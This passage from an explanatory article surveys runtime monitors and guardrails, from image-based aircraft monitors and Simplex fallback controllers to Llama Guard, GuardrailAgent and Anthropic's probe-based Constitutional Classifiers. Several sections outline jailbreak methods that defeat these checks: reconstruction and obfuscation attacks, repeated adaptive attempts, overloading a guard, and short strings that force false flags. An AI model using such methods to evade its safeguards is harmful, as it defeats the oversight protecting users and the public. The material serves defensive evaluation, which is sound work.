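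which gives a safety gain of about 0.102. The observed 0.097 is only slightly lower, so the monitors do seem to have mostly separate blind spots.

The ODD and OOD monitors are poor at finding errors. The ODD monitor rejects 21% of the images and catches 23% of the errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would catch 21%. The OOD monitor is also only slightly better than chance. The model is right on about 78% of the images that each of them rejects, nearly the same as its overall rate. The OMS monitor does better, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

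Most of the reduction in residual hazard comes from using fewer of the model's answers. With all three monitors, the system accepts 59% of the images, and the model is wrong on 17.7% of those, compared with 20.2% of all images without any monitor. The system would give a pilot wrong results about half as often, but each accepted result would be only slightly more likely to be right.

The third monitor's apparent performance depends on the order in which engineers add the monitors. Adding the OMS monitor last catches errors on another 2.3% of all images but rejects correct results on another 3.6%. Adding the OOD monitor last catches the same additional share of errors but rejects correct results on another 10.8%. The third monitor therefore rejects about 1.6 correct results for each additional error it catches in the first case, and about 4.7 in the second.

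The rejected correct results include some from outside the approach cone, where nobody intended the system to work. An aviation authority may want the system to reject those images however accurate the model is. In that case, the ODD monitor enforces a limit on use, and how well it predicts errors matters less.

#### The same monitors on damaged images

The OOD monitor is more useful when the image quality changes. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage to the test images, each at three levels. Since the ODD monitor doesn't read the image, the table gives some of the results for the other two:

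| Damage | Model's error rate | OOD safety gain | OOD availability cost | OMS safety gain | OMS availability cost | Residual hazard with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.000 |
| Noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.000 |
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.126 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
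| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.275 |

On noisy images, the OOD monitor catches every error because it rejects almost every image. With mild noise, it rejects 99.8% of images, although the model is still right on 68%. This effectively turns the detector off whenever the camera is noisy. That may be the right response to a rare camera fault, but it is little indication of how well the monitor can tell good results from bad ones.

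Frosted blur causes the opposite problem. At the medium level, the model's error rate nearly doubles to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejects only 19% of the images, the same share as for undamaged images. The blur apparently leaves the four image statistics mostly within their usual ranges. Adding the OMS monitor raises the share of errors caught from 16% to only 29%.

The OMS monitor catches only 12% of the errors under mild noise and 6% under severe noise. It reads activations that the noise has already disturbed. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend using the OOD monitor to remove clearly damaged images first. They also conclude that even the individual monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical systems.

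### Filtering the prompt and then the reply

Language-model products often check both the prompt and the reply. To measure what the second check adds, researchers need to know which prompts would have caused harm without it. If the model refuses a jailbreak by itself, the second check has nothing to catch, so failing to flag the reply doesn't count as a miss.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence of the same name. The paper's first test included over 1,400 jailbreak prompts, regardless of how the model replied. On the open model ChatGLM3-6B, Llama Guard 4 flagged 67.6% of the prompts. The figure rose to 72.0% when a flag on either the prompt or the reply counted. These figures do not show how many harmful replies got through, because some of the unflagged prompts may have led to refusals.

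For a second test, they kept only the prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply from ChatGLM3-6B, according to an automatic evaluator. Every miss in this set is therefore a harmful reply that the input check would have allowed:

| Defence | Prompts missed at the input | Share of those caught at the output | Stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
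| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
| AutoDefense, output only | n/a | 47.3% | 47.3% |

Llama Guard 4 stops 59.2% of the attacks at the input. Its output check catches 13.7% of the rest, which adds 5.6 percentage points and brings the total to 64.8%. About 35% of the attacks still succeed.

The output check may catch so few of the remaining attacks because it has the same weaknesses as the input check, which uses the same model. Llama Guard 4 caught 53% of harmful replies in the *RealGuard* tests. If it had caught that share here, only about 19% of the attacks would have succeeded. The two test sets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. A disguise in the prompt, such as an encoding or a fictional role, may also carry over into the reply and cause the output check to miss the attack too.

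AutoDefense, a group of language-model agents that reads only replies, caught 47.3% of all harmful replies. If its misses were independent of Llama Guard's misses at the input, the two together would let through 0.408 × 0.527 = 21.5% of the attacks. Nobody tested this pair in the study, but the estimate shows why an operator might choose different products for the input and output checks.

GuardrailAgent first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, a second tool compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. A third tool compares the model's reply with about 900 earlier jailbreak replies. When this output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system can add the prompt to its collection of known jailbreaks, so that the input check can recognize similar attacks later. Starting with an empty collection,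 the input check reached an average detection rate of 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

The two input tools appear to complement each other. Chang and colleagues reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of these, 232 got past the first tool, but only 48 also got past the second, and 20 of those drew a harmful reply. However, the rewording targeted only the first tool, and an attacker who knew about both could try to evade both.

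GuardrailAgent's lead is probably due in part to its collection, which includes prompts made with PAIR and GCG, two of the attack methods in the test. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts, which a language model had written, even though many were plainly innocent. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1%. GuardrailAgent is also slow for use in a chatbot, averaging 6.8 seconds to check the prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check the reply.

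### A first check that switched off the others

In all these systems, each check can only add rejections. A different arrangement uses the first check to decide whether the others run, which saves computation and spares ordinary users some false alarms. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes an attempt at this arrangement and what went wrong.

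In the first design, a classifier scored each prompt for risk. If the prompt looked risky, the software paraphrased it and marked it as untrusted text before passing it to the model. If it looked safe, the software passed it to the model with no defence. On a set of 300 harmful requests, the classifier labelled 116 as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

In this arrangement, the later defences apply to a harmful request only if the first check catches it, so two checks must agree to stop it. If 40% of the 116 cleared requests succeed against the undefended model, then 0.40 × 116 / 300 = 15% of all 300 requests succeed even if the later defences are perfect. On both models tested, the gated design let through more attacks than simply marking every prompt as untrusted text.

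Cascades such as Anthropic's use a check that needs little compute to select cases for a more compute-intensive one. They have the same weakness if the first check misses too much. Designers can set its threshold low, because a false alarm at that stage only triggers the second check. Bayoumi and colleagues instead removed the classifier and applied their defences to every request.

The final design marks the user's message as untrusted text and adds a reminder of the model's safety rules. After replying, the same model checks whether its reply is harmful, in a fresh context without the user's message. With a fixed set of attack prompts, fewer than one in ten harmful requests succeeded on either of the two models tested, far fewer than without any defence.

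The protection was much weaker when another language model attacked and could revise its prompt up to ten times. Nearly half of the harmful requests then succeeded on one model and about one in eight on the other. The layered design still had the lowest attack success on both models, although on the second model its advantage over the safety reminder alone was not statistically significant.

Repeated attempts explain most of the increase. In a smaller test on the first model, an attacker who never saw the replies did almost as well as one who saw them. Repeated attempts also make layered checks less effective. If two checks together miss 4% of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34% chance of getting through at least once.

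In the same study, adding the safety reminder when untrusted text was already marked lowered the attack success rate on the first model by only about two percentage points on the fixed prompts. Reviewing the reply then cut the remaining successes by nearly half. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both input defences rely on the model obeying an added instruction, while the review takes place away from the attacker's text.

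They add that 73% of the requests that defeated the marking also defeated the reminder, so the two input defences fail on largely the same requests. However, the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so an overlap of 60% would be expected even if the failures were unrelated. The attacker also wrote separate prompts for each defence, so the comparison shows that some harmful goals are easier to achieve than others, but not that the same prompt would defeat both.

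The layered design wrongly refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless test requests than the undefended models did. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Most of the wrong refusals came from the input defences. The review of the reply accounted for 16 of 49 on the first model and 4 of 64 on the second, so an operator could test whether the review alone gives most of the protection with fewer wrong refusals.

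## What the system does when a check fires

A check protects people only if the system has something safer to do when the check rejects a result, and enough time to do it. A filter that flags a streamed reply after the user has read it is too late, and so is a monitor that detects an overlooked pedestrian when the car can no longer stop. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for machine learning don't examine what the system does after the alarm.

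### Detection delay and braking distance

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a pedestrian 20 metres away. The vision model misses the pedestrian, and a monitor detects the miss. With *v* for the speed, *t* for the delay before the brakes act and *a* for the deceleration,

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 12.1 metres to brake to a stop. If the monitor triggers the brakes within 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 2.8 metres before braking and stops about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If the monitor takes one second, as in the earlier example of 50 network runs one after another, the car travels 13.9 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. Even a perfectly accurate monitor can't prevent this collision if it takes longer than 0.57 seconds.

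### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture builds this kind of limit into its rule for switching to a backup. Engineers first proposed the architecture for safely testing new, complex controllers, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) of NASA describe it as an emerging way to bring machine learning and other unverified software into aircraft.

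Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe three components. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time. The states from which it can do so form its recoverable region. A decision module chooses between the two controllers at every time step:

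1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next step.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the system carries out the command.
4. If it is outside, the module discards the command and the baseline controller takes over immediately.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that drives at up to 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. At full speed it needs 0.2 metres to stop. They added a safety distance of 0.2 metres, and 0.01 metres for any part of an obstacle that sticks out between two sensor beams, so at full speed the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 metres away.

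Suppose the sensors detect an obstacle 0.45 metres away and the neural network proposes to continue straight ahead at full speed. One step later the distance would be 0.37 metres, so the module rejects the command and the rover brakes at once, stopping 0.25 metres from the obstacle. If the module waited until the distance fell to 0.37 metres, the rover would stop at 0.17 metres, inside the safety distance.

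The guarantee holds even if the network's commands are nonsense, but it depends on accurate sensor readings, a correct model of how the rover moves and the proof for the baseline controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof by checking the baseline controller's commands at run time too. The baseline controller can then be a neural network itself, as in the paper's case study on preventing collisions between F-16 aircraft.

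Some systems have to switch to the backup very early because it can do so little. Phan and colleagues also studied an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup, the baseline controller, can only turn off the pump and can't remove insulin the patient has already received. The decision module therefore has to simulate the effect of a dose before the pump delivers it.

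#### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until someone turned it back on. The neural version returns control automatically and retrains the network in the meantime. The rover's network gets control back once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, nearly twice the distance that triggers a switch away from the network at full speed. The gap between the two distances stops the controllers from constantly alternating.

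While the baseline controller drives, the network keeps outputting commands, but they are not executed. The software simulates the result of each command and trains the network with a large penalty for any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The decision module intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates.

Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting positions. Before the retraining, it issued an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After the retraining, it issued one in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement would probably be smaller if they were moved.

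### Slowing and stopping an aircraft

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applies the same principle to an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway. Four monitors run beside it:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
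| GPS | Tracks the distance from the centreline using satellite velocity data | Preferred source |
| Conventional computer vision | Looks for the centreline's edges and patterns | GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Calculates movement from acceleration | Neither of the other two estimates is available |
| Network confidence | Tests whether the camera image resembles the training data | To decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or stopping |

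The system can let the aircraft continue normally, slow it down or halt it. Slowing down is useful when the evidence is uncertain, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates, which avoids needless stops on a runway.

Cofer's team tried to provoke errors by training one network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon, and training another only on afternoon images and running it at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations. The team reports individual runs rather than failure rates, so the demonstrations show that the arrangement can work but not how often it would fail.

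Because three monitors estimate the same distance, losing the GPS signal doesn't force the aircraft to stop. But the conventional vision software seems to rely on camera images just as the network does, so a dirty lens could affect both.

### When no simple controller can see

This approach suits taxiing because stopping is usually safe and because satellite and inertial data can locate the aircraft without the network. But satellite data can't locate pedestrians on a city street. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that for many tasks it is hard to design a simple controller that doesn't need machine learning to perceive its surroundings. Cofer questions whether engineers can make the monitor and the backup easier to verify than the network.

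Complex vehicles therefore often fall back on a human driver or on emergency braking. Handing over to the driver is dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction. If a driver took five seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car at 100 km/h would travel 139 metres in that time. Emergency braking avoids that wait, but it can be unsafe on a motorway.

Another option is to keep using the model and give it better data. Ferreira and colleagues describe backup cameras, software that removes haze from images, and high-resolution sensors that examine only the doubtful part of a scene. The system could also give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it can't tell a car from a truck. These measures work when the cause of the error is known and correctable. Removing haze won't help a model recognise a dog if "dog" is not one of its categories.

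The problem is easier in operating systems. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guardrails for models that manage memory, storage and processor time. The conventional rules these models improve on usually still exist, and they can often take over at once because they need little history. The paper recommends switching to them after illegal or repeatedly poor decisions. For an early warning, such as a gradual change in the inputs, logging the event may be enough. If no fallback is feasible, the system can stop low-priority tasks to free resources.

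### Responses for language models

A text assistant can usually hold a reply for a moment without causing harm, so its designers have more options than a car's designers do. The right response depends on what kind of error the check has found:

| Response | Errors it suits | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Content that is harmful in any wording | The user gets no answer |
| Redact | A harmful detail that software can locate, such as a card number | A useful detail is missing |
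| Retry with feedback | A correctable mistake, such as a wrong format or a claim that contradicts a record | A delay, and possibly a worse answer |
| Use another model | Requests that are dangerous mainly because the first model is so capable | A weaker answer |
| Ask for confirmation | Actions that may not match what the user wants | An extra step |
| Send to a person | Unclear cases with serious consequences | A long wait, plus staff time |

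OpenAI advises developers to add a user's message to the stored conversation only after it has passed the checks. Otherwise the software sends the blocked text to the model again with every later message.

A retry suits the shop assistant's false 60-day returns period because the check can supply the correct figure from the shop's terms. The Guardrails AI library lets developers apply a preset correction first, check the result again and ask the model for a new answer only if the corrected one still fails. Each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to get past the check, as with an attacker's repeated attempts, so the software should limit the number of retries and then handle the failure another way.

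Confirmation works when the user has information that the system lacks. A customer who reads "Refund $39 to the card ending in 4417?" can notice that the card is wrong. But a customer who wants a refund that the policy forbids will confirm it, so confirmation can't replace a permission rule.

When most flags are false, human reviewers spend a lot of time for each real failure they find. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the check produced about 1,095 flags, of which 95 were correct. At three minutes each, a reviewer would need about 55 hours to read them all.

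### Answering with a less capable model

Claude Fable 5 and its successors are among Anthropic's most capable public models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request to these models for offensive cybersecurity, biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and a few tasks in developing advanced language models. If a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the app runs it again on an older or less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message.

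The replacement model depends on the hazard. Biology requests go to Opus 5, but cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that Opus 5 also hands some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but answers biology questions under its own safeguards. The system blocks requests to extract a model's hidden reasoning instead of sending them to another model.

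The second model has no proof of safety, unlike a Simplex baseline controller. It is safer only because it is less capable and can give an attacker less help, and it has its own checks. Switching to it is a poor response to a false statement, because its lower capability probably makes it more likely to get the facts wrong.

This kind of fallback lets a provider use a very strict check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected many false alarms, but it considered the possible misuse catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. The company says the new version still generally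 catches harmful content but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether fewer false alarms came with more misses.

A false alarm can have effects beyond a weaker answer. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the classifier may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. A web page or file that the user didn't write can also trigger the classifier. Under the billing rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers pay for a flagged biology request even if the first model wrote nothing, and then pay for the second model's answer.

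OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company similarly sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead holds the response while a further automated check runs. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI can temporarily run this check on all of that account's requests, including those on unrelated topics. Repeated false alarms can therefore slow down the user's other work.

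Users also need to know that a switch has happened. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A researcher who doesn't know about such a limit may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work and draw wrong conclusions from it.

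### When the check itself fails

A guard model can crash, time out or run out of capacity. The system then either releases unchecked output (failing open) or refuses every request (failing closed). *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a July 2026 post on tianpan.co, describes an outage in which every request failed for forty minutes because the safety classifier had timed out, even though the main model was working normally. The post argues that most teams end up with one or the other by accident, through the way their code handles errors.

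By default, OpenAI's *Guardrails* library treats a check that fails to run as having found no problem and lets the request continue. The documentation calls this mode "fail-safe", although in safety engineering that term normally means that the system moves to a safe state. Developers have to turn on a separate "fail-secure" mode to get an error instead.

Suppose the shop's guard is unavailable 0.5% of the time and the assistant handles a million exchanges a month, 100 of them harmful. A system that fails closed refuses about 5,000 requests a month, while one that fails open releases about 5,000 unchecked replies, including on average one harmful reply every two months. Most shops would rather fail open if the harm is a rude reply, but even one reply every two months that helps with a biological weapon is too many.

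The calculation also assumes that outages happen at random. Guard models often have less spare capacity than the main model, so an attacker may be able to overload the guard and send harmful requests while it is down. Failing closed is safer against this attack, but it lets the attacker shut down the service. An attacker may not need an outage to block users. The tianpan.co post cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 flag more than 97% of the requests containing them. Someone who planted such a string in a shared prompt template could block nearly every user of the template.

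A system can use different rules for different outputs when a check stops working. The shop could hold refund commands in a queue until the permission check works again, so customers wait longer but don't lose any money. For ordinary replies, it could run a simpler check, such as a search for card numbers and addresses, and release whatever passes. The software should count every reply that skipped the main check and alert someone if the number rises.

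The fallback can fail too. Anthropic's developer documentation says that if the second model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. An operator therefore needs enough capacity on the second model for the expected number of flags, including false positives.

### Learning from rejected cases

Ferreira and colleagues report that companies commonly store large numbers of images from systems in operation, label them later and use them to retrain the model. Saving the cases a monitor rejected focuses this work on likely errors and provides test data for future monitors. Phan and colleagues compared 71,000 updates made after interventions with three million additional samples of ordinary training, and found that the updates helped the rover's network more.

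The log should include both the rejected output and its replacement. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues used two methods to train networks to balance a pendulum. When a network proposed an unrecoverable command, one method replaced it with a safe command and trained the network on the replacement. The other trained the network on the rejected command, with a penalty attached. In 1,000 test runs, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command every time, and the penalised networks never did. A network trained only on safe commands apparently doesn't learn which ones to avoid.

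Someone has to review the rejected cases before developers train a language model on them. If only 9% of the flags are correct, a model trained to avoid everything in the log would mostly learn to refuse harmless requests. The same review can improve the check, because each confirmed false alarm is a new example of acceptable content. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests for this purpose. Many users rephrase the request or leave instead of reporting it, so the tianpan.co post recommends that people also review a sample of the blocked traffic.

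The log of rejections doesn't include the errors that the check missed. To find those, reviewers also need a sample of accepted cases. For example, the physician who reviewed claims that the cardiology checker had accepted found that some were wrong.

Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could trigger automatic retraining again and again, so the system has to guard against this. A retrained check also needs a trial in shadow mode, like the one at Uber, before it can block anyone. Databricks offers such a mode in its AI gateway.

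## How deployed systems arrange their checks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best-documented checks on a commercial language model, because the company has published compute overhead, refusal rates and attack results for several designs. They guard Claude models only against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Separate classifiers for prompts and replies

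The first version, from 2025, used a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with. College chemistry homework is allowed, for example, but making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons is not. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial training examples for two classifiers. One read each prompt, and the other read the reply as Claude wrote it but did not see the prompt.

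Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refused another 0.38% of harmless queries. Outsiders whom Anthropic paid to attack the system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic worries most about these because someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions.

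*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful question into harmless pieces. The attacker might paste in a program whose functions each return a word or two, then ask the model to join the words and answer the resulting question. The prompt classifier sees only ordinary code. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker tells the model to disguise its reply, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply classifier sees something like a recipe.

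These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

Both attacks work because neither classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the prompt and the reply together, reading the reply in small batches as the model writes it. The researchers found that their existing prompt classifier could do this without special training.

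The designs were compared by asking attackers to find one strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A language model graded the answers against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unguarded model. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

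The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old pair in about 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in about 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair, mainly because a larger model now read the replies.

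### A cheaper classifier in front

The next design was a cascade. A smaller classifier, with about a third of the running cost, read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the full one. If the full classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, although it never makes the final decision. The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Part of the saving came from newer models and better software, since the updated full classifier needed three times less computation even without a first stage.

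Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the attacks in this programme worked on all eight questions. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Replacing the first classifier with a probe

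Most of the cascade's cost came from reading harmless conversations. The final design gives that job to a linear probe, which scores activations that Claude computes anyway. The researchers illustrate the saving with Gemma 3, an open model family from Google. A probe on all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version, with 4,096 activations per layer, needs about

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

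A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is difficult because each label describes a complete exchange. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns into instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give that opening a 50% chance of being harmful, based on the text that followed it in training rather than on the opening itself.

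The researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not condemn a reply. They then weighted the training error at each token *t* by

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions in the reply)

where *z*(*t*) is the averaged score. Suppose a harmful reply has scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions. The weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe can rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it recognises the harm when it appears. In a harmless reply, a single confident alarm also gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms. That suits a streaming check, where one flag cuts off everything that follows.

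On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4% of harmful replies. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and nearly as well as the full one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it is better suited to selecting cases than to refusing them.

The final system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes.
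2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues and no other classifier runs.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
4. The software combines both scores and decides whether to stop the reply:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system stops a reply when the final score is above 0, and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the reply continues. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the reply stops. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's, but only if it is well below 0.

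Anthropic tried this in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, since the probe uses almost none. This reduction, by a factor of about 8, matches the reported saving.

| Design | Computation (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production |
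|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system. A rebuilt version of the same design with stricter control of false alarms, shown in the first row of the table, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, but slightly higher than the rates of the two designs before it. Compute overhead fell by far more, to about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4 by Anthropic's estimate.

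Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so the system wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of all traffic.

### Why the probe and the classifier work better together

Cunningham and colleagues compared how the checks ranked the recorded attacks. The scores of the probe and the full classifier were less closely correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the full classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, which takes more compute. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results for every pair. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and full classifier, so the result doesn't depend on finely tuned weights.

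The reason for the lower correlation is less clear. The classifier has to decode a disguised meaning from the text, while the probe reads the activations of a model that must already have decoded it to answer. This would help the probe most against reconstruction attacks. But Oldfield and colleagues found that access to the original computation usually adds little to what a monitor can learn by having the model reread the conversation. The probe also uses a larger model than the classifier does, which may explain some of the difference.

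Anthropic adds that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final output. The red-team results are better evidence for this than the earlier tests of probes on recorded prompts, because the red-teamers attacked a live system that included the probe. The results still don't show how well the probe would resist attacks by itself.

### How much the attack results can show

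The vulnerability rates in the table are based on very few events. If the old pair and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the old system's rate. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

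The time attackers needed is more persuasive evidence. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. A well-funded group could spend far more time and automate the search, as the experts who broke the cascade did.

An attack that drew out 40% of the criteria on every question would not appear in these figures, because the threshold was half of an unguarded model's score.

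All of this concerns a single class of harm. The system looks for forbidden content, as do the classifiers Anthropic has since added for the Fable models, so it would pass an output that states a false returns period.

### OpenAI's checks on public models

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but its first check identifies the conversation's topic. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 has a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A safety reasoner, a language model trained to apply a written policy, then checks whether the response breaks that policy.

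A topic is usually easier to recognise than an intention, so a first classifier that filters by topic can be simple. However, it sends harmless requests, such as biology homework, to the second stage, and it might miss a conversation in which every chemical has a harmless code name. Cunningham and colleagues note that their own first stage differs because it looks for jailbreak attempts directly.

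Activation classifiers, which OpenAI added for the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6, could help with such cases. They read the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the software pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to resume or block it.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* presents an open model of the same kind as the reasoner. That model can take considerable time and computation, which helps explain why the reasoner doesn't read everything. On two sets of moderation examples, OpenAI's internal reasoner reached F1 scores of 82.8 and 81.3, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning reached 79.8 and 81.0. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a model that reasons from the policy, though the classifier needs retraining when the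 policy changes.

OpenAI also tries to find jailbreaks before attackers do. It reports using more than 700,000 hours of computation on data-centre chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and it planned to continue after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, fix it and test again.

Another layer checks accounts rather than single exchanges. At OpenAI, automated agents and human reviewers look for users attempting cyberattacks, biological weapons work or distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. They investigate afterward, so they can't prevent the first harmful reply, but they can connect requests that look innocent individually, even across several accounts. OpenAI also reserves its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities for vetted users.

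### Different checks at different stages

The arrangement for the public is only the last of three that a new model passes through. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxing (confining software so that it can reach only what it has permission to use), blocking safeguards, monitoring and the model's own alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document, gives the emphasis at each stage:

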